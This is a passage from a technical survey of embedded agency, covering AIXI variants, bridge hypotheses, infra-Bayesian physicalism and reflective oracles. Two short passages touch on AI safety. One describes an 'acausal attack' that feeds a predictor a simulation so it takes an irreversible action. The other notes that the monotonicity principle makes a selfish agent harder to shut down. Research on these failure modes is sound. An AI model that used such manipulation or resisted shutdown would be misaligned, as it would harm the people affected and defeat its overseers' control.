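The designers can reply that they need only an approximation, just as engineers build bridges without simulating every atom. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be useful even if nobody can run it. But they argue that embedded agents also face problems of a different kind from those the ideal solves, so approximating the ideal is not enough.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of this part of the survey, goes further and denies that practical methods approximate such ideals at all. A strong chess player does not even roughly follow the rule "consult every possible player and weight their advice by past results", though the player's moves may resemble the ones that rule would produce. Another commenter cites minimax search, which finds perfect chess moves by examining every line of play. No computer can complete it,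 but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The first commenter responds that many different procedures have the same ideal result, and some give much worse results than others when cut short. For example, five terms of one well-known series for π give 3.34, while five terms of another give 3.143.

The first commenter is right that a method isn't good just because it is a shortened version of an ideal. Sterkenburg makes a related point about approximating M. Anyone who uses an approximation must eventually stop calculating and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. Running the approximation longer does not restore the guarantee for all computable worlds.

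Designers can do without that guarantee, but they need a ρ that ranks their candidate programs well in the worlds they are likely to be in. If the true values of two programs are 0.875 and 0.75, errors of less than 0.0625 in each cannot reverse the ranking. Ranking well enough becomes harder as the number of candidates grows, because the equation selects the program with the highest estimated value. If ρ greatly overestimates the value of one program in a million, the equation may select that program even if ρ is accurate for all the others.

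The approximation must also include the effects of the designers' calculation and of the agent's own computing when they are large enough to change the ranking. It can treat the computer as a box that takes two seconds to answer and gives off 300 watts, instead of simulating it step by step. Such a coarse model can run much faster than the computer it describes. Many engineering questions don't require even this, since the strength of a shield, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of it.

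Where people react to the forecast, the approximation must also predict their reaction. Suppose a maintenance crew takes less care of a machine when its forecast chance of survival, p, is high, so that the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.9, which ignores the crew's reaction, lowers the actual chance to 0.45. A forecast of 0.6 is correct, since 0.9 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.6. A correct forecast exists here because the crew's reaction changes gradually with p. The competitor's reaction jumps from one design to the other as soon as the ranking changes, so no forecast is correct unless the answers are allowed to be random, as with reflective oracles.

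## Finding the agent in a model of the world

Even a complete and accurate simulation of the physical world would not give the designers ρ, because they would still need the map from the world's state to π_t. They can at least point to the machine on which they install π_1, but an agent that predicts its own future has only its data and must work out which object in its model of the world those data come from.

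### The Heating Up game

In Soares's Heating Up game, taking a single prize from the box earns 1. Cracking the box open requires a long calculation and earns 10, unless the heat from the calculation destroys the prizes. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a box and a computer, and both computers run the same program on the same data. In one room the box is beside the computer, so the heat always destroys the prizes. In the other, the box is too far away for the heat to matter. If the agent assigns a probability of ½ to being in each room, cracking the box is worth 5 on average. If it is 95% sure that it is beside the box, cracking is worth only 0.5, and it should take the single prize. A complete physical model of both rooms determines what the heat does in each, but it doesn't determine these probabilities.

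Soares also raises a difficulty about what the agent "could have" done. If the agent and its world are both deterministic, the part of the world called the agent does one particular thing, and it is unclear what would follow if it did something else. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its hypotheses take actions as inputs, so it can run them on any sequence of actions. A simulation of physics that already contains the agent has no separate input for the agent's actions.

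Some readers of Soares's paper objected that a heat sensor would be enough. If its readings are among the agent's observations, the agent can learn which of its actions come before a rise in temperature, just as it learns any other regularity. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) also thinks the example is poor. He argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs will learn what those calculations do to the environment. Without that control, the problem is somewhat unfair, though the agent could still predict the heat after similar experiences.

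This objection is convincing if the agent overheats often and without lasting damage, but less so if it has never overheated, because it would then have to infer from general physics that the hot machine in its model is the one it runs on.

Wyeth suggests a different example, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent did not choose. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler version, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. Suppose that cleaning a room earns a reward of 1, smashing the equipment earns 0, and staying outside earns 0.7. If radiation makes the robot smash the equipment half the time, entering earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot should stay outside.

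AIXI would keep entering. It compares sequences of actions assuming it will carry them out, and in its record, "enter, then clean" has always earned 1. The record also contains many cases of "enter, then smash", but AIXI does not plan to smash anything. Extra sensors would not help, because AIXI predicts the percepts correctly and is wrong only about its own future actions.

Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened AIXI" recalculates at every step which actions it chose in the past, and treats any difference between those choices and what it did as an effect of the environment. Its record would show that choosing to clean in this room led to smashed equipment half the time. But this works only if the recalculation is free of errors, and radiation could cause errors there too.

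### Bridge hypotheses

A bridge hypothesis links an agent's internal data to physical states. One such hypothesis might be that the first bit of each observation is the voltage in a particular wire. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger lists how to choose reasonable prior probabilities for these hypotheses as an open problem. An agent that also acts needs another link from its chosen actions to physical events, such as the signals that move a robot's arm.

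An address alone is fairly short. Picking out one of N places takes log₂ N bits, so an address among the 10^120 bits Lloyd estimates for the observable universe takes about 399 bits. The hypothesis also has to specify how to read the physical state at that address. In a deterministic world, each extra bit in the true hypothesis adds at most one error to the total that a forecaster using M can make, so the extra length might seem acceptable.

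Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, respond that practical learning methods can make many more than one error per bit. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering the right password, and a wrong attempt reveals only that it was wrong. Finding a 10-bit password can take up to 1,024 attempts, and finding a 20-bit one can take more than a million. They also expect a bridge hypothesis to be longer than the laws of physics. An agent that prefers short hypotheses would then be choosing more by the length of the bridge hypothesis than by the simplicity of the laws.

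They describe other errors that come from measuring simplicity by an agent's own data. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of an observation, so "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than the true hypothesis. If the difference is ten bits, the false hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the true one's weight, and no observation can count against it until the camera goes dark. Physically, the event may be just a towel over a lens, and a law of physics that depended on it would need a long description of that particular camera.

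Their most unusual example is an "acausal attack". An agent in some hypothetical universe simulates the surroundings of an agent in ours, the victim, and stores the simulated observations where a very short rule can find them. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 20 bits shorter than the true one, its prior probability is about a million times higher. Both hypotheses predict the same data until a moment the simulating agent chooses, so the victim can't rule out the simulation before then. At that moment, the simulating agent could make the simulation diverge from our world to induce the victim to take an irreversible action. The attack requires the victim to consider such agents and predict what they want in some detail, so it is mainly a worry about extremely capable predictors.

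### Inferring the past from the present memory

A bridge hypothesis may identify where an agent's data are, but the history in Orseau and Ring's equation also includes the agent's earlier states. The agent knows about its earlier states only from its memory, which the environment can alter. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion to their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring examine agents whose environment can rewrite their memory but not their code.

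Such an agent can prove that its memory is false when the memory contains an action that its policy would not have chosen. This gives little protection, because an environment can let the agent act for 100 steps, delete the last 50 from its memory, and change the last observation that remains. The agent would have taken every action still in its memory, so it cannot detect the change.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some environments can falsify the memory of a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent infinitely often. Such agents can settle into behaviour that a program can predict, so the environment can prepare false histories containing the right actions. A knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions to eliminate hypotheses as fast as possible, seems harder to deceive. Orseau and Ring argue that no program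 can keep predicting its actions, so an environment can falsify its history only finitely many times without giving it a way to notice.

They also show that random choice can help. Suppose an environment keeps returning an agent to the same memory state and rewards it only for acting differently from before. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it earns nothing. If there are two actions, an agent that flips a coin earns half the maximum reward on average.

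An agent that doubts its record has to start from its present memory m, without knowing what came before or even how much time has passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose this probability:

P(m) = Σ_q w_q · (the sum of γ_t over all times t at which environment q produces m)

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, and the time weights γ_t add up to 1. Suppose the time weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. An environment that always produces m gives m probability 1. An environment that runs through all possible memories once and reaches m at the third step gives m probability ⅛. If the two environments start with equal weights, an agent that finds m in its memory should assign them probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. Earlier steps have to count for more, because equal weights on infinitely many steps cannot add up to 1.

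The calculation leads to a regress when the agent also acts. To evaluate an action, the agent has to predict its own later choices. Its later self will not know the past either, and will have to consider every earlier state it might have come from and what it would have done there. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by giving equal weight to every sequence of actions the agent could have taken.

This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and the memory contains ten 1s. An environment that copies the agent's actions into its memory produces this memory for only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions, while an environment that always prints 1s produces it for all of them. The formula therefore favours the printing environment by 1,024 to 1, apart from the prior weights. But if the agent's policy is to always output 1, both environments were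 certain to produce that memory. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities".

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most developed attempt to do without bridge hypotheses. It replaces the agent's address in the world with a test for which programs the world runs, and the agent is located wherever the world runs the agent's source code.

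An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent uses. It treats every distribution in the set as possible, without ranking them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. This allows for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that one cannot express as a probability.

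In the shield example, the shield had a value of 3/4 + w/4 and the heart alone a value of 1 − w/2, where w was the weight of the law with gliders. Designers who know only that w is between ¼ and ½ can compare the worst cases. The shield's value is at least 0.8125, and the value of the heart alone may be as low as 0.75, so they install the shield. They need to know the range of w, but not its exact value. If w lay between 0 and ¼, the worst cases would be 0.75 for the shield and 0.875 for the heart alone, and they would leave the shield out.

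An agent inside its world cannot describe that world in full, so sets of distributions suit it as hypotheses. Such a hypothesis can make definite predictions about some features of the world and leave the others open.

### Which programs a world runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs and consider every possible table of their outputs. Only one table is correct, but an agent with limited time does not know which. Each hypothesis can use its own kind of physical state, such as particles, fields or the cells of a grid.

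The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and adds a third item, α, the set of output tables that nothing in the physical world distinguishes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If α contains one table that gives 16 and another that gives 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If every table in α gives 63, the physical world runs the calculation.

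Let y be the table of outputs and x the physical state. A belief about y, α and x belongs to the bridge transform if it meets two conditions:

- α always contains y.
- Take any rule that replaces each table with some table, apply it to y, and discard the cases in which the new table is outside α. What remains, as a belief about y and x alone, must be one that the original hypothesis allows.

The second condition expresses the idea that if the world does not run a program, a different output from that program would have made no physical difference. Because of the discarded cases, Kosoy and Appel's sets also contain assignments whose probabilities add up to less than one.

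For a small example, take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. The hypothesis gives no probability for the output, but it does give the lamp's behaviour for each output:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Program outputs 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Program outputs 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The probability that the lamp is on and the world does not run the program is at most 0.3, because it would be the same if the output were 0, and the lamp would then be on only 30% of the time. Similarly, the probability that the lamp is off and the world does not run the program is at most 0.1. The probability that the world does not run the program is therefore at most 0.4.

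A simple mechanism can produce the same lamp behavior. With probability 0.6 the lamp displays the program's output, and with probability 0.4 it lights up three times out of four regardless of the output. Kosoy and Appel prove in general that, for one program with two outputs, the highest probability that the world does not run the program is 1 minus the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two rows are. For this lamp the distance is 0.6, so the limit is 0.4. The limit would be 1 if the rows were the same and 0 if they never overlapped.

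The transform gives only an upper limit. It also allows the world to run the program for certain, since a closer look might reveal some small detail that depends on the output.

The method needs sets of distributions. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other output to compare it with, so the test counts every world as running that calculation. According to Kosoy, ordinary probabilities lead to much the same result, with more or less every program always running.

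### Locating the agent and defining its goals

The agent's own source code is among the programs on the list. For each history of actions and observations, a program calculates what the agent does next. A history is real if the world runs the agent's code on every earlier stage. To evaluate a policy, Kosoy and Appel keep only the cases in which the agent follows that policy in all real histories. The evaluation therefore does not depend on what the agent would do with a false memory.

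A world may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. If it contains none, every policy has the same result there, so that world doesn't affect the choice. Hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely therefore have more influence on the choice, whereas AIXI assumes that it exists. The towel problem also becomes less serious, because a law that depends on one camera now requires a long addition to the physics.

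An agent's goals have to refer to something that all its hypotheses have in common. Soares gives the example of an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, meaning carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If its best theory describes the world as quantum fields, the agent needs a way to find the carbon atoms in them. Kosoy and Appel define goals over the outputs of programs and the set α, which have the same form whatever the physics. A simulation of atoms is a program, so a history that contains diamond counts as real if the world runs the programs that simulate it.

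They apply the same idea to an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. A region of the grid's history counts as real if the world runs the programs that calculate its cells from earlier cells. A glider in a sufficiently detailed simulation therefore counts as much as one on the original grid. This doesn't suit designers who want to protect one particular physical heart.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel use a loss, where lower is better. The agent's loss is that of the copy that fares best, so if one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another has 0.7, the agent's loss is 0.2. If that copy's history stops early, they assume the worst possible continuation. For example, if the only copy's life ends when its final loss could still have been anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.9.

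### The monotonicity objection

The bridge transform gives these losses an odd feature. Suppose the lamp is on with probability ½ whatever the program outputs, and an agent has a loss of 1 if the world runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. The transform always allows for the possibility that the world runs the program, so the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the agent does. Its wish that the program not run therefore has no effect on its choices.

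Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never increases the loss, and call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy explains it with an agent whose only possible experiences are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing neither room must be the worst case and seeing both must be the best, however unpleasant the green room is. More generally, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

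People don't seem to have preferences like these, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, which they rank roughly by plausibility:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, and a theory of human preferences may need something extra, such as a rule for which copy a person expects to be.
- There may be a mistake in the formalism.
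- No agent can be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst outcome.
- The principle may be right, in which case one should accept its consequences.

They also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. An artificial agent that followed it on someone's behalf would go wrong mainly when choosing between the end of everything and something even worse, and by then much else would already have failed. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

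*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement with a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, the transform keeps only the beliefs in which α is as large as the hypothesis permits, so the world runs no more programs than it has to. If the lamp behaves the same way for both outputs, the transform implies that the world does not run the program. The worst-case loss of the agent that wants to avoid the program is then 0 instead of 1.

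Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but expected it to interfere with learning. With the original transform, a more detailed description of the world can only narrow down what the agent believes about programs. With the conservative one, more detail might show that the lamp's colour depends on the program after all, and the agent would have to withdraw its earlier conclusion. The newer definition gives agents a more believable range of goals, but it makes their beliefs depend more on how finely a hypothesis describes the world.

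Another later work, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, addresses a gap in the original theory, which assumes that the world is in a definite physical state. It models an agent as a policy and a memory tape inside a quantum system, and uses the bridge transform to find which copies of the agent exist in that system and which observations they have recorded. This is a toy model, but finding which memory states the world contains is close to what a map from the world to π_t has to do.

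### What takes the place of ρ

This theory has no single distribution that gives the probability of π_t after π_1 to π_(t−1). Instead, it uses a prior over physicalist hypotheses and the bridge transform, which together determine a worst-case loss for each policy. The transform replaces the map from the world's state to the agent's state.

The prior is still missing, and Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural counterpart to Solomonoff's distribution among the open problems. A user also has to supply the link between physics and programs that each hypothesis contains. In the lamp example, the transform could determine how far the world runs the program only because the table already gave the lamp's behaviour for each output. Kosoy and Appel expect simple hypotheses to contain such links without mentioning any particular observer, but they have not proved that agents of this kind learn faster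 than AIXI-like ones.

Heating Up also remains difficult. If the agent tells a separate computer to run the long calculation, that instruction is an action, and a hypothesis can link it to the temperature. But for a given source code, the theory compares policies only by the actions they output, so it does not help the agent decide how long to think before it acts.

Orseau and Ring's designers would be comparing source codes. Kosoy and Appel define a measure of intelligence for this purpose, based on how rarely a random policy does as well as the agent. If one in 1,024 policies from a fixed baseline has a loss equal to or lower than the agent's, the agent scores 10 bits. They see no obvious counterpart to AIXI with an infinite score, partly because an uncomputable agent has no source code for a world to run. But they expect computable agents with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist.

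A computer can calculate the worst-case loss exactly if the lists of programs and physical states are finite and there are finitely many hypotheses, each defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The calculation is then a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, but the obstacle is its size. Three programs with one-bit outputs have 8 possible tables, which form 256 sets, and the second condition of the bridge transform has to hold for 8^8 replacement rules, or about 17 million. Ten such programs have 1,024 tables and 2^1024 sets. An agent's source code adds a program for every history the agent might encounter, so even a simple agent needs far more than ten.

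## Distributions that can predict themselves

When a competitor reads the designers' calculations and destroys whichever heart the designers rate higher, no pair of definite values can be correct. Random answers remove this contradiction. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed the reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself, and sometimes answers at random. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this oracle to build a mixture that gives positive weight to worlds containing the mixture's users.

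### When the oracle may answer at random

A question to the oracle has three parts: a machine T, an input string x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The machine is a program that can flip coins and can put questions to the same oracle. The question is whether T, given x, outputs a 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. It is reflective if it obeys two rules for every question:

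- If T outputs a 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs a 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with this particular oracle, so the oracle's answers help determine whether those answers are right. If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random with any probability.

Suppose T outputs a 1 with probability 0.3, outputs a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. For p = 0.2 the oracle must answer 1, because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. For p = 0.6 it must answer 0, because 0.5 is greater than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For any p from 0.3 to 0.5 it can give either answer. If T always outputs a 0 or a 1, the oracle has this choice only when p is exactly the probability of a 1.

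### A machine that does the opposite

Let D be a machine that queries the oracle about whether D itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, D outputs 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q.

If q were less than ½, D would output a 1 more than half the time. The first rule would then require the oracle to always answer 1, which would make q equal to 1. If q were greater than ½, D would output a 0 more than half the time, and the second rule would make q equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be ½. D then outputs a 1 with probability exactly ½, and neither rule applies.

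The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If D queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7, the oracle has to return 1 with probability 0.3, and D outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

The competitor's trap is a version of D. Let T simulate the trap and output 1 if the shielded heart survives and 0 if the unshielded one does. The competitor asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and sets the trap for the shielded heart if the answer is 1. The only consistent answer is a fair coin flip, so each heart survives with probability ½. The designers can predict this correctly, but the prediction doesn't help them choose. If the competitor instead waits and destroys whichever heart the designers install, both designs have a value of 0, and a forecast of 0 for both is also consistent.

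D receives a random answer and not the number q, which prevents a contradiction. If D could calculate q, it could output 0 whenever q was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be certain, so the rules would require q to be 0 or 1, but either value would make D do the opposite. The same problem would arise if D could only estimate q to within ⅓. Leike and colleagues use an argument like this to show that no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle.

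### Why a consistent oracle exists

The oracle has to answer questions about all machines consistently, and D is only one of them. The proof that this is possible uses a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which some input to a rule is also one of the rule's outputs for that input.

For D alone, one can draw the argument as a graph. The horizontal axis shows an assumed value of q, and the vertical axis shows the values that the rules permit if D runs with that q. The rules permit only 1 when q is below ½, only 0 when q is above ½, and everything from 0 to 1 when q is exactly ½, so a vertical line at ½ connects the two horizontal parts. A connected graph from the top left to the bottom right has to cross the diagonal, where the assumed value is also a permitted one.

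For all questions together, an oracle is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each question. Given any list, one can ask which lists the rules permit when the machines run with it. Generalizations of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantee that some list permits itself, provided that two conditions hold:

- For each question, the permitted values form either a single number or an unbroken interval. This holds because the rules either settle the answer or leave it free.
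- The graph has no gaps. If T outputs a 1 with probability greater than p under some list, a finite number of steps is enough to bring the probability above p. Those steps involve only finitely many questions, so any list with nearly the same answers to them leads to the same verdict.

The proof does not give a way to find such a list, but Leike and colleagues added a search that finds one in the limit. They put all possible questions in order. At level k of the search, a table contains answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k. The search runs the machines in those questions for k steps each and rejects the table if a machine already violates a rule, with some allowance for rounding. At the next level it adds a question, halves the rounding step and lets each earlier answer move by at most one new step. If no table passes, the search goes back and tries a different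 one at an earlier level.

Suppose the question about D comes first and D needs ten steps to produce its output. Every answer passes until level ten, so the search might begin with 0. That answer can rise by at most ¼ + ⅛ + … + 1/1024 = 511/1024. At level ten the only answer that passes is 512/1024, so the search has to go back to the start and choose ½.

Each level has finitely many tables, and the existence proof shows that some path continues forever, so the search revises each level only finitely many times and its tables converge to a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, but the search is far too large to carry out, since level ten already has about 10^30 possible tables. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to machines that output symbols from any finite alphabet, which an agent with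 more than two actions needs.

### A mixture that contains its own users

A machine can turn the oracle's answers into a probability by bisection. If T outputs a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 with probability 0.7, the answers for p = ½, ¼, ⅜ and 5/16 are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The probability of a 1 therefore lies between ¼ and 5/16, and ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth.

If T outputs a 1 with probability 0.3, a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the bisection ends somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle's answers may be random, so the end point can vary between attempts, and Leike and colleagues use its average. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Every machine's output probabilities then add up to 1, which removes the missing probability that affected M.

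They then form a mixture over all machines that can use the oracle. As with M, a machine's weight can halve for each extra bit in its description. A machine with the oracle can approximate the mixture's predictions from below by running the hypotheses and adding up their contributions. So some machine T* makes those predictions, perhaps with some probability missing, which the oracle fills in as it does for any other machine. The completed mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses. This definition isn't circular, because the weights at each step depend only on the mixture's predictions at earlier steps.

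An agent that plans with the mixture can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a machine that outputs a 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer either way, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. Exact ties are what make AIXI's choices so hard to compute, and the oracle breaks them at random.

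The agent is therefore an oracle machine too. Connecting it to a computable environment gives a larger oracle machine, which produces the full record of the agent's actions and percepts. A mixture over the machines that produce such records gives this one a positive weight, so the mixture has a grain of truth even when the world contains agents that use it.

Before this construction, researchers knew of a grain of truth only for small classes of agents. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every policy that cooperates until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies its opponent uses, its best reply is also in the class. If the class is expanded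 to include the policy that copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class. Adding that reply too changes the beliefs of any agent that uses the class, which changes its best replies.

With the oracle, agents can also plan against one another without an infinite regress. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player uses the oracle to find the best reply to the other, the only consistent outcome is that both choose each side with probability 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

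A grain of truth guarantees good predictions only for what actually happens. Leike and colleagues consider two agents that play matching pennies repeatedly without knowing the game. Agent 1 repeats α, α, β, while agent 2 always plays α, so agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins a third. Agent 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of agent 1's pattern, but with a suitable "dogmatic" prior it expects a disaster if it plays β, so it never does and never learns that it could win more. Both agents still correctly predict the results of their own play.

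Thompson sampling avoids this failure. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for some time as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable environment do this, the probability that each is playing almost a best reply approaches 1. But Orseau and Ring's designers install a program only once, and they also need good forecasts for programs they will never install, which a grain of truth does not provide.

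### An agent that predicts its own choices

Reflective AIXI, the agent that plans with Leike and colleagues' mixture, still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its actions as well, using one mixture for its policy and another for its environment. It evaluates an action by predicting what it would do afterwards, instead of searching for the best sequence of later actions. Its convergence results assume, without proof, that its policy is in its policy mixture. A reflective oracle makes it possible for the mixture to include that policy, in the same way as before.

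Wyeth combines these ideas in "self-reflective AIXI". This agent has a single mixture ξ over complete histories of actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, but its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. At time t it chooses

a_t = argmax over a of E_ξ[ γ_t · r_t + γ_(t+1) · r_(t+1) + … | h, a ]

where h is the history so far, r_t is the reward at time t, and the expectation E_ξ covers the agent's own later actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore plans only one step ahead and predicts the rest.

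This keeps the cleaning robot out of the radioactive room. If radiation has made the robot smash the equipment on half its visits, self-reflective AIXI expects the same odds next time, whereas AIXI always plans to clean. Self-reflective AIXI also doesn't need to recalculate its past choices, as hardened AIXI does.

The simpler agent handles some faults less well. If a fault always swaps "left" and "right", the record contains the movements the robot actually made. When the robot finds that moving left leads to reward, it selects "left" and moves right. Hardened AIXI could learn to select "right". Wyeth considers the simpler agent's behaviour reasonable because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants, assuming it has control. That defence works for an abstract theory, but an engineer would want the robot to compensate for the fault.

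With the oracle, it also matters less whether an agent uses one mixture or two. Wyeth shows that the single mixture over histories differs from the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures by at most a constant factor. With enough evidence, an agent that starts with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment can learn that they are connected, and one that starts with connected beliefs can learn that they are separate. But the constant factor can be very large, so the two kinds of agent may act differently for a long time. Wyeth and Hutter's copying environment shows that no such equivalence holds for M.

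### Sink or swim

Predicting one's own later actions creates a new difficulty. Wyeth illustrates it with an agent that wants to cross from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, so it jumps. Self-reflective AIXI first has to predict whether it would swim. If it puts the probability at 0.4, it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

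The robot stays out of the radioactive room because it doubts its own later actions, so removing that doubt altogether would bring back AIXI's mistake. Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust solves the problem. According to his theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value if it gives nearly all its weight to one hypothesis, which must describe the environment correctly and predict that the agent will keep following its own decision rule.

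Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't greatly underestimate any action, but its estimates for actions it wouldn't take can be much too low. He suggests that "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair, though he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

A version of the island example with invented numbers supports his doubt. Let the agent be 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and give the remaining 1% to a hypothesis under which it jumps and then sinks. Two outcomes are consistent:

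- The rule selects staying. Jumping would then contradict the 99% hypothesis, so when the agent considers jumping, only the 1% hypothesis remains. Jumping has a value of 0, and staying is indeed the better choice.
- The rule selects jumping. The 99% hypothesis then remains in place, and it predicts that the agent will swim once it is in the water, because swimming is the best action there. Jumping has a value of 0.99 and is indeed the better choice.

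In both cases the agent's confidence in its own rule is justified. Raising that confidence to 99.9999% does not rule out the first outcome, so self-trust alone cannot guarantee good behaviour. A cooperative oracle would have to select the second outcome.

Catt and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that an agent's forecasts remain reasonable after actions it would not normally take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that this condition fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. It offers another solution, in which the agent plans k steps ahead, relies on predictions of its own behaviour only after that, and increases k over time. With k = 2, the swimmer plans the jump and the swimming, so it crosses. But the robot with k = 2 plans entering and cleaning, so it goes back into the radioactive room. Longer planning solves the island problem by assuming that the agent has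 more control over its later actions, which is justified only if it has that control.

### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds its theory around such agents and calls a hypothesis about the complete history a "universe". A universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions and for its percepts, which may depend on other agents that are predicting the agent. The agent keeps a weighted mixture of universes and updates the weights after each of its own actions and each percept. A grain of truth here means that the true universe, including the agent, has positive weight. When this holds, the agent's predictions of its own behaviour and that of other learning agents converge, even if the world changes over time.

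Because the agent treats its own actions as evidence, it can use them to predict agents that resemble it. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. Each initially gives this possibility some weight, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior.

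With these rewards, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose the initial probability is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Both agents defect in the first round. If an independent policy had a 50% chance of defecting, the matching moves double the odds that the other is a copy. After three such rounds the odds are 8 to 9, and after four they are 16 to 9, or 64%, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If the initial probability is much lower, they may defect forever, because some independent policies always defect and further defection is no evidence against those policies.

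A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating doesn't make the other agent cooperate, so defecting earns more whatever the other does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view, partly because it permits this cooperation.

The paper proves that, under a grain of truth, its agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" in repeated games. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, which are nearly correct about what happens but may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The proof requires the mixture to give every finite history a positive probability, because otherwise the forecast after an unexpected action would be undefined.

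The paper also suggests these agents as an idealized model of agents built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data), which likewise predict actions and observations together. Such models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily show what would happen if someone set an action from outside. The paper gives this as another reason for its evidential approach.

### The reflective universal inductor

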